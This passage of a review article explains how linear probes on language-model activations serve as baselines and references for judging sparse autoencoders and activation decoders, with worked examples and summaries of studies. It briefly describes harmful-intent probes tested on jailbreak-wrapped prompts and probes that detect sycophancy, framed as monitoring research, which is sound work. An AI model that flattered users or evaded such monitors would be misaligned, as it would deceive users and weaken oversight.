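# Linear probes as the yardstick for newer interpretability methods

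## What a linear probe measures and how it is used to judge other methods

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about a concept that people have labelled, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted probes at every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing the system. Two groups of language researchers independently introduced the same idea that year, according to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Probes take little extra compute to run because the network already computes the activations. Google has used probes,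 not all of them linear, to catch misuse of its Gemini models, drawing on the work on cyberattack requests described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

Several newer methods also extract information from activations, and researchers often judge them by comparing them with a linear probe. The usefulness of this comparison depends on what the probe measures.

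### From an activation to a decision

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. It produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and token position. In this field, "activation" usually means the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs.

Training a probe takes a set of texts with labels, for instance film reviews marked 1 if positive and 0 if negative. The researcher runs each review through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and records the activation h at a chosen layer, either at one token or averaged over all of them. Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of h, and a single number b, the bias. Together they turn an activation into a score, and a squashing function, the sigmoid, turns the score into a probability:

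s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With a toy activation of two entries, h = (3, 1), weights w = (0.5, −1) and bias 0.2, the score is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the probability about 0.67. The decision is "positive" if p exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, which amounts to a score above zero. Training picks the w and b that make the average cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

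L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. The loss is mild for a confident right answer and heavy for a confident wrong one: a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the review is positive and 2.30 if it is negative. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

The trained probe gives a classification of each example and a direction w in activation space, along which the score rises fastest. Later comparisons use the two separately.

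Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three positive reviews the scores 2.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and two negative reviews the scores 0.4 and −1.2. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a positive and a negative review. The positive reviews at 2.1 and 0.9 score above both negatives, while the one at −0.3 scores above only the negative at −1.2. The positive review therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83 (a tie would count as half a pair). Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies three of the five reviews correctly. Moving the threshold to 0.5 raises that to four but doesn't change the AUROC. AUROC therefore doesn't penalize a method for a badly set threshold, but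 it can also hide that a threshold chosen on one kind of text fails on another.

### The methods that probes judge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation from a small number of parts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual form. An encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where h is the activation and ReLU, a common choice of function, sets negative values to zero. A decoder then computes the reconstruction ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. The list f has 16,000 or 65,000 entries in the SAEs the paper mostly studies, and a training penalty forces nearly all of them to zero on any given token. Each entry is called a latent and has its own direction in activation space. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the texts on which a latent is active and names it, for example "starts with S". A k-sparse probe is a classifier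 that may use only k of the latents, whereas a dense probe uses every entry of the raw activation.

A steering vector is used to change a model's behaviour rather than to detect a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the usual method, which starts from two groups of prompts, such as ones the model refuses and ones it answers. The researcher averages the activations within each group and subtracts one average from the other to get the vector v. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the output shifts towards refusal or away from it. A probe's weight vector can also serve as v, although the direction that best detects a concept often differs from the one that best steers it.

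An activation decoder is a language model that takes in activations and puts out text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that takes one or more activation vectors and a question in English, such as whether the sentiment is positive. Each vector is rescaled and added to the decoder's own activations at a placeholder token. Part of the decoder's training uses seven classification datasets rewritten as yes/no questions, so on that part it learns from the same sort of labels as a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs no question. One model turns the activation into a description, a second model turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards a close match. The second model can recover 60 to 80%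 of the variance in the activations from the descriptions, but the descriptions also contain false specifics. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the faults of question-answering decoders, and adds that a decoder can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Because of these faults, a decoder's output needs an outside check, which a probe seems to supply.

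### What high accuracy licenses

If a probe does well on examples it has not seen, the concept is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations recovers it. That claim holds for one model, one layer, one definition of the concept and one dataset. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that statements about linear representation have no definite meaning unless all four are specified. It cites a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the squares as "mine" or "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A low score may therefore mean that the information is missing, that the concept was labelled in the wrong terms, or that the information has a form no weighted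 sum can extract.

A high score also does not show that training put the information there. Alain and Bengio found that probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits cut the error from 8% to 2% using only its random features.

A larger problem is that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the procedure, in which researchers train the probe on stored activations after training the model, and the probe's score doesn't depend on the model's own task. An activation can therefore contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials in which the model had answered incorrectly. The probe recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

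To test for use, researchers have to intervene. Amnesic probing removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the model carry on from h′. If performance on the task drops, that is evidence that the model relied on what went missing. If nothing changes, Barez and colleagues warn, the model may still have used the information, since it can hold a second copy elsewhere.

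Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made a finer-grained intervention using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. They ranked the latents of an SAE by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to each latent. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing latents that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1% for random ones. In a stricter test that ranked latents on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the margin narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The probe's direction as a whole did influence the model, but the experiment undermines the inference that the model relies on the particular latents the probe weights heavily.

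### Control tasks

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. A flexible classifier with enough training data can memorise which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang devised the control task to measure this. Their real task was tagging words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

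A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network could have got most of its score by memorization. This is a large part of the argument for keeping probes linear. Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer beat the second on accuracy, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0, which suggests that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

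Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is odd because "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and the best possible solution is a pure lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when its experiments replaced the trained model with a random one, so the activations matter too. Belinkov doubts that a method designed for single words extends to properties of whole sentences, which most safety work studies.

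Researchers have still adapted the random-label control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to classify the internal states behind a model's written-out reasoning as successes or failures. If success is more common at some positions in the reasoning, a probe could score well just by inferring a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. Such a control rules out only the shortcut its designer thought of. A truth probe that actually tracks a sentence's topic would succeed on the real labels and fail on random ones, so it would be rated highly selective.

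### Four jobs, two kinds of use

When a probe serves to judge another method, it may be doing any of four things.

A linear probe can serve as a baseline on the same task. Chanin and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's first letter, compared them with the best-matching SAE latent for each letter, and found that no SAE performed as well as the probes.

A linear probe can check that information is present in an activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained natural language autoencoders on synthetic texts in which every fact was known. A fresh linear probe decoded some facts correctly 55 to 72% of the time, but the autoencoders' descriptions stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time. The probe's result allows Dingeto to attribute the errors to the decoder. If the probe had also failed, the natural reading would have been that the activation lacked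 the facts.

A linear probe can supply a reference direction. To find the "starts with S" latent among thousands, Chanin and colleagues chose the one whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's weights (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, 1 if they point the same way). They also used the probe's direction to explain why this latent was inactive on the token "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The word-specific latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, but it was active at about five times the strength. Removing it damaged the model's spelling of the word, but removing only the part left after projecting out the probe's direction had almost no effect. This intervention supports using the probe's direction as a reference, and most reference directions lack such support.

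Finally, a linear probe can be part of a benchmark score. Chanin (2026) observes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody knows the true features of a language model, so developers of sparse autoencoders rely on proxy measures. For each of 61 labelled tasks, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fitted a separate logistic probe to each latent and kept the best result. Other scores measure how much a probe's performance changes when latents are removed.

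These jobs fall under two kinds of use. In baseline use, of which the rival is the clearest case, the probe is compared with another method on a task whose right answers come from elsewhere, normally from human labels. In reference use, the probe's own output or direction counts as the right answer, and the other method is scored on how well it agrees. Presence checks and reference directions belong here, though Dingeto's experiment is mixed because it used known facts to judge whether each description was true and the probe only to judge presence. Benchmark components can be of either kind. A one-latent probe is scored against the labels, whereas a score based on damage to a probe uses that probe as the standard.

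Scoring a method by its agreement with a probe, rather than against the labels, penalizes the method for being right where the probe is wrong. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on a yes/no task. One method is always right, a second copies the probe, including its errors, and a third is also right 90% of the time but makes its errors independently of the probe. Scored against the labels, they get 100%, 90% and 90%. Scored by agreement with the probe, they get 90%, 100% and 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement ranks the copy above the perfect method, and the agreement scores alone would not reveal the error.

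Errors in a probe are easier to find when it serves as a baseline than when it serves as a reference, the standard of truth used to score the newer method. A carelessly trained baseline makes the newer method look better than it is, but anyone with the same labels can train a better probe and correct the comparison. A baseline that exploits a quirk of the dataset makes the newer method look worse than it is, and a test on data without the quirk will usually reveal this. Finding an error in a reference requires some source of truth other than the probe, and researchers often use a probe because they lack one.

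## Sparse autoencoder features against probes on the same classification task

The simplest way to compare an SAE with a probe is to give both the same classification task. Researchers train one classifier on a few SAE latents and another, the probe, on the raw activations. Both use the same labelled examples and are scored on new ones. The probe serves as a baseline here, since the labels supply the right answers.

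Researchers had a reason to expect the latents to do well. A dense probe can put weight on every entry of the activation, so it can fit accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few latents, each standing for roughly one concept, has fewer ways to fit such patterns. It might therefore perform better when examples are scarce, labels are unreliable or the test data are out of distribution. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias. However, an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so the latents miss some of the information in them.

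### Building a classifier from latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, set out the usual procedure. They run each text through the language model, take the activation at the last token and pass it through the SAE's encoder to get the latent values z. For each latent i they compute the difference between its average value on the positive and on the negative training examples:

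gap_i = | mean of z_i over positives − mean of z_i over negatives |

The SAE probe is a logistic regression fit to only the k latents with the largest gaps. Its L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The dense probe is a logistic regression on the raw activation. Its L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all the weights without setting any to zero. Both classifiers then score held-out texts from the same source and, in some experiments, from a different one.

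Ranking latents by the gap between their mean activations on the two classes can pick the wrong ones. Suppose one latent is 0.6 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one, while another averages 9 on harmful requests and 8 on harmless ones, with a lot of overlap. The first separates the classes perfectly, but a one-latent probe would use the second because its gap is 1 rather than 0.6. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own SAE probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They add that correcting for each latent's scale helped Kantamneni and colleagues when probes used fewer than 32 latents and made little difference above that. A very small SAE probe may therefore score poorly because of the ranking rule as well as the latents.

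### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoder features with probes on the task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

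To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and included harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Its jailbreaks and innocuous instructions, such as a request for synonyms of the key words, did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

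The dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training set, and fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. With around 20 latents, SAE probes fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples from the same distribution. On the shifted set, they did distinctly worse than the dense probe, although the team had predicted they would do better. Choosing the latents by L1 regression instead of by mean difference gave similar results, so the ranking rule probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

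A second experiment removed the limit on the number of latents. The team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so any loss in performance had to come from errors in the reconstruction. On familiar data, the loss was about 0.002 of AUROC. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 for the original SAEs and 0.039 for the fine-tuned ones. AUROC is the share of harmful-harmless prompt pairs that the probe ranks correctly, so a drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that wrongly ranked pairs rise from one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The reconstructions kept enough information to classify familiar prompts but lost some that mattered for unfamiliar ones.

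The baseline scored 0.999, so SAE probes could beat it by at most 0.001, and the study had almost no way of detecting an advantage. It also could not show whether SAE probes are more robust to some harder shift. The size of their loss is still informative, and Smith and colleagues had said in advance that they would count a close result as encouraging. They had also used SAE latents to remove misleading formatting cues from the data, which probably helped the dense probe too.

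The team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. It cited this result and negative findings from other groups, and said the probing result alone would not have been enough.

### 113 datasets and the quiver test

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification datasets, because a single task can be unrepresentative. The tasks include simple questions, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, and ones that are hard for any method, such as whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with the core results repeated on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used either 16 latents, to be easier to interpret, or 128, to be more accurate. The number of latents in the dictionary hardly affected the results, but SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once made better probes, even though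 sparsity is the main appeal of SAEs.

The SAE probes were compared with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. With so many candidates, the result depends heavily on how researchers choose among them. If they try many SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test set, some will beat the baseline by luck.

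The "quiver of arrows" test avoids this by imitating a practitioner who can't see the test set. The practitioner trains every available method, picks the one with the highest validation AUROC and uses it on the test data. The researchers run this procedure with only the baselines, then with SAE probes added, and report the change in test AUROC.

Adding SAE probes to the methods a practitioner chooses from can lower the test score. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and gets 0.87 on test data instead of 0.89.

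Something like this happened with plentiful, balanced data. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the quiver slightly lowered average test performance. The authors did not find this surprising, since a helpful bias matters least when there are enough examples to learn from. They therefore made the conditions harder:

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison |
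|---|---|---|
| Data scarcity | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Covariate shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

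The quiver test needs validation data that resemble the test data, so the last two conditions use a direct comparison instead. In the first three, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, even though practitioners following the procedure would have chosen them for up to 40 datasets. Under covariate shift, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

One latent failed under distribution shift because it tracked the English words "living room" more closely than the concept. On the task of spotting that phrase, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent was strongly active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

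The study also found one case where a single latent was less affected by labelling errors, as researchers had hoped. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single grammar latent matched the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and the 128-latent probe did better than logistic regression. A classifier with one input can't fit individual labelling errors. Over all the sentences, however, the three classifiers were about equally accurate when judged by the vote, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences where the vote agreed with the labels.

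The quiver test measures a fairly narrow kind of usefulness. An SAE probe that trailed the best baseline by 0.001 on every task would add nothing to the quiver, even if it used just 16 latents that a person could read. The choice of layer also tilts the comparison a little. The experiments used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and a concept spread over many latents at one layer might take only a few at another. According to a reply to this objection under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the post that accompanied the paper, using a single layer favours dense probes somewhat but probably didn't make a big difference.

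### Why an earlier, hopeful result disappeared

A few months before the paper, the same lead authors had reached the opposite conclusion in a blog post on about 60 of these datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, they beat the baselines on more than 40% of datasets, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels. The post called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, a recommendation the paper withdrew.

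The main change was to pick the winning method by validation score. The SAE wins on very noisy datasets that had excited the researchers came from taking the highest test score after the fact. Using validation scores, they could not reliably predict which method would win, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

This mistake is easy to make when counting wins, because two equally good methods with independent random errors will each win about half the time. A method can therefore win a third of comparisons without there being any reason to use it. The blog post had reported a warning sign, which was that SAE probes both won and lost by their largest margins at small training sizes. The reversal on label noise is harder to trace to one cause, because the paper also used a different SAE, covered more datasets and reported average differences.

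### Which tokens the classifier reads

Most of these results come from classifiers that use the activation from a single token. The phrase that determines a prompt's label may appear in the middle, and the last token's activation may contain little information about it. How a classifier combines information across tokens matters as much as whether it uses latents or raw activations.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in 2024, reported the best-known result in favour of SAEs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. For each latent, they took the highest value it reached anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). On synthetic test prompts, the max-pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On a test set labelled "human", the advantage disappeared, and raw activations from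 the last token did better. Bricken and colleagues suggested that max-pooling may have overfitted to the synthetic prompts, since it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt. They presented all of these findings as preliminary.

Max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations. If a latent stands for dangerous pathogens, its maximum over the prompt shows whether they came up anywhere. Entries of the residual stream generally don't have a meaning of this kind. If two tokens have activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), the entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 4), a vector that neither token had. Bricken and colleagues pooled raw activations this way as a comparison, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this is a weak baseline.

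As a stronger baseline, Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention probe. It has two learned vectors, q and v, and scores a prompt with activations h₁ to h_n as

score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + … + a_n(v·h_n)

a_t = e^(q·h_t) / (e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·h_n))

The vector v works like the weights of an ordinary probe. The vector q sets how much each token counts, and the shares a_t add up to 1. If q·h_t is much larger at one token than elsewhere, the score comes almost entirely from that token. The authors compared the approaches on 60 of their datasets:

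| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of max-pooled and last token | Better of attention-pooled and last token | 8.7% |

Pooling only the latents made SAE probes look nine times as successful. Giving the baseline a way to pool removed more than half of those wins, though the remaining 8.7% is still well above 2.2%. The attention probe is also not strictly linear, because the shares a_t depend on the activations. The figures indicate that pooled latents beat a last-token linear probe on about a fifth of the datasets but rarely beat the best simple classifier trained on raw activations.

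Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reported results from OpenAI that were more favourable to SAE features, but they used a weaker baseline. They used GPT-4o activations to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on max-pooled SAE latents generally beat last-token probes on raw activations, but fell behind on sentiment when training data were scarce. Max-pooling caused this shortfall, because an SAE probe on the last token alone did better. They also confirmed that max-pooling makes raw-activation probes worse.

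They also got the benefit of pooling by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and training a linear probe on the last token. The question encourages the model to gather the relevant information there. These "prompted" probes matched the SAE probes when training data were plentiful and needed fewer examples, but they required running the model on the extra text. They also generalized better when the language or format changed. In four such tests, SAE probes did worse than plain last-token probes in two, while prompted probes did at least as well as the plain probes in all four.

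Smith and colleagues found little benefit from pooling when classifying harmful intent, and they suspect that Gemma already collects that information at the token that closes the user's turn. The attention probe is also not the best possible baseline. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts, and replaced the weighted average over tokens with a maximum.

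These differences make it hard to compare the positive and negative studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that they need not contradict each other, since they differ in the activations, the pooling, the selected latents, the classifier and the baseline. It warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling. For example, the studies reached different results under distribution shift. When Bricken and colleagues translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, a computer encoding of text, the latents reached an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations, while the "living room" latent failed on French. The Gemma SAEs were trained mostly on English text, and Anthropic's SAE was trained on a mixture that was 90% biology. This difference in training data may explain part of the contrast,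 but neither study tested this directly.

### Newer autoencoders

SAE designs have improved since these studies, at least on their own training objectives. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 to see whether probing performance had improved too. They found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

Work from 2026 has not changed this comparison much. *Shaped SAEs* introduces a design that clearly beats older SAEs on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* assumes that part of every activation is unsuited to sparse description, and adds a 24-dimensional dense channel beside the SAE to absorb that part. This reduced the number of latents that are active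 on a large share of tokens by up to 84% and improved sparse probing on Gemma-2-2B.

The 113 datasets have also become a benchmark for comparing SAEs with one another. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that one of its SAEs on Gemma-2-2B reaches an average AUROC of 0.79 with one latent and 0.86 with five. Such scores can rank SAE designs, but a practitioner deciding whether to use an SAE at all also needs a dense probe's score.

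In recent studies that include a dense probe, it tends to be more accurate than classifiers built on SAE features. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained an SAE probe and a raw-activation probe to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Gemma-2 models. The SAE probe was less accurate but easier to interpret, with a few large weights and the rest near zero, while the raw-activation probe spread its weight over thousands of entries. The pattern also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a model trained on neutrino detector data and used a linear probe to predict large errors in the estimated direction of a particle. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's validation tests for that task.

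### What a loss says about the autoencoder

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, accepts the results but disputes what they show about SAEs. In a public exchange about the DeepMind study, he argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents might not yield sparse probes that generalize much better than dense ones. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, sparse probes will disappoint however good the SAE is, and that should lower expectations of interpretability in general.

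Even a perfect SAE could score below a dense probe when the label covers many concepts and the SAE probe is limited to a few latents. Suppose there are 50 equally common kinds of harmful request, every harmful prompt is of exactly one kind, and each kind has a latent that fires on all prompts of that kind and no others. A probe limited to five latents detects 10% of the harmful prompts and gives the other 90% the same score as harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55, since a tie counts as half. A dense probe can add up all 50 directions and come close to 1.

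Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind study and the 113-dataset study, replied that he would have been content with SAE probes that came close to linear probes. He argued that a large gap implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. He added that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't. He said he had also lost confidence in SAEs because of their failures at other tasks and their known defects.

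The two positions are closer than they look. Marks's hypothetical and the toy case both fall under Nanda's first possibility, in which the labelled concept doesn't correspond to a few latents. We can't tell from the gap between a sparse probe and a dense one whether this mismatch or a flaw in the SAE is the cause. The probes on reconstructions are better evidence because they have no limit on the number of latents. A complete decomposition would reproduce the activation exactly, so a probe trained on the reconstruction would lose nothing. The loss of 0.039 to 0.048 therefore counts against the SAEs that DeepMind used. Marks agrees that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs in particular.

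*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also found that probes outperform SAEs. It uses artificial activations built from known features, so the toy case's mismatch between labels and real features can't arise. Logistic probes on 4,096 of the most frequent features reached an average F1 score of 0.974, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The best SAE reached about 0.88. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the gap reflects a real limitation of current SAEs, but the result can't show how much of the gap in language models has the same cause.

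A commenter on the study by Smith and colleagues suggested that the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that almost perfectly matches the labellers' concept of harmful intent. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower than a probe trained on the labels, even though it had found the concept that interpretability researchers want to know about. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict the model's later behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the labellers' judgements of harm.

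Smith and colleagues offer four explanations of their own and suspect that several are true together:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. It might depend on the values of the labellers, though in that case it is surprising that the dense probe generalized so well.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE's latents represent the component concepts messily.
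- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so that a sparse probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- Latents may represent misleading cues just as well as they represent the real signal, in which case a limit on their number does nothing to favour the signal.

If latents are messy or missing, better training might fix that. If important concepts don't break down into a few latents, the problem is more fundamental. If the problem is misleading cues, it would make sense to keep SAE probes but remove the latents that track those cues.

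Marks regards that last approach as a fair test of interpretability because it uses what people understand about the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a version of it with a language model in place of a person. For three tasks where SAE probes performed poorly on shifted data, they took the top eight latents, had OpenAI's o1 rank them by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and dropped the least relevant ones. On two of the tasks, cutting eight latents to one raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. On one of these, the "living room" task, o1 correctly ranked the latent described as "mentions of living rooms" first, but its description didn't indicate that it would be inactive on French text.

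## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks that contain a probe

Developers also need to compare one SAE with another. Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide, because an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything. Researchers have therefore devised scores based on labelled concepts, and many of these scores include a probe. How much the probe's errors matter depends on whether the score treats the labels or the probe's output as the correct answers.

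### Searching for a latent that matches a label

The 61-task score in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* is the probe loss, the lowest cross-entropy that any one-latent probe reaches on a task:

probe loss = min over i, w, b of the average of −[y log σ(w z_i + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w z_i + b))]

Here y is the label, σ is the sigmoid and z_i is the value of latent i before the SAE sets the weaker latents to zero. Guessing on a balanced task gives a loss of 0.69.

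At that stage, z_i is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. The one-latent classifier is therefore a linear probe on the raw activation, restricted to the SAE's encoder directions, so an unrestricted probe can always match or beat it on the training data. A larger dictionary offers more directions to choose from, and the best one tends to score better even if the extra directions are meaningless. The paper reports that the probe loss generally improves as dictionaries grow, and some of that improvement may come from the wider choice.

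A probe with one weight and a bias can introduce little error itself, so the main risk is in the labels. If the positive reviews in a dataset are longer, a latent that tracks length may score best on the sentiment task. The paper acknowledges that the metric relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, and calls it "quite noisy".

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test among its eight evaluations. It uses 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues select latents and fit the k-sparse probe much as Kantamneni and colleagues did, but first average each latent over the text's tokens. They train the probe on 4,000 examples and report its accuracy on 1,000 others. Their main results use k = 1. A later version of the test, called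 sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Sparse probing tests only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, so that each latent wrote the wrong vector into the reconstruction, its probing accuracy only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. An SAE with random weights and the same average number of active latents scored 0.744. A score of 0.75 could therefore look like a weak but meaningful result even if the dictionary has learned nothing.

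### Feature absorption

The "starts with S" latent that stays silent on "short" is a case of what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one. They proved that the sparsity penalty encourages this. Take a general feature f₁, such as "starts with S", and a specific feature f₂, such as "short", which never occurs without f₁. Both are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

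| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On the word "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is perfect for every δ. The average sparsity penalty, however, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

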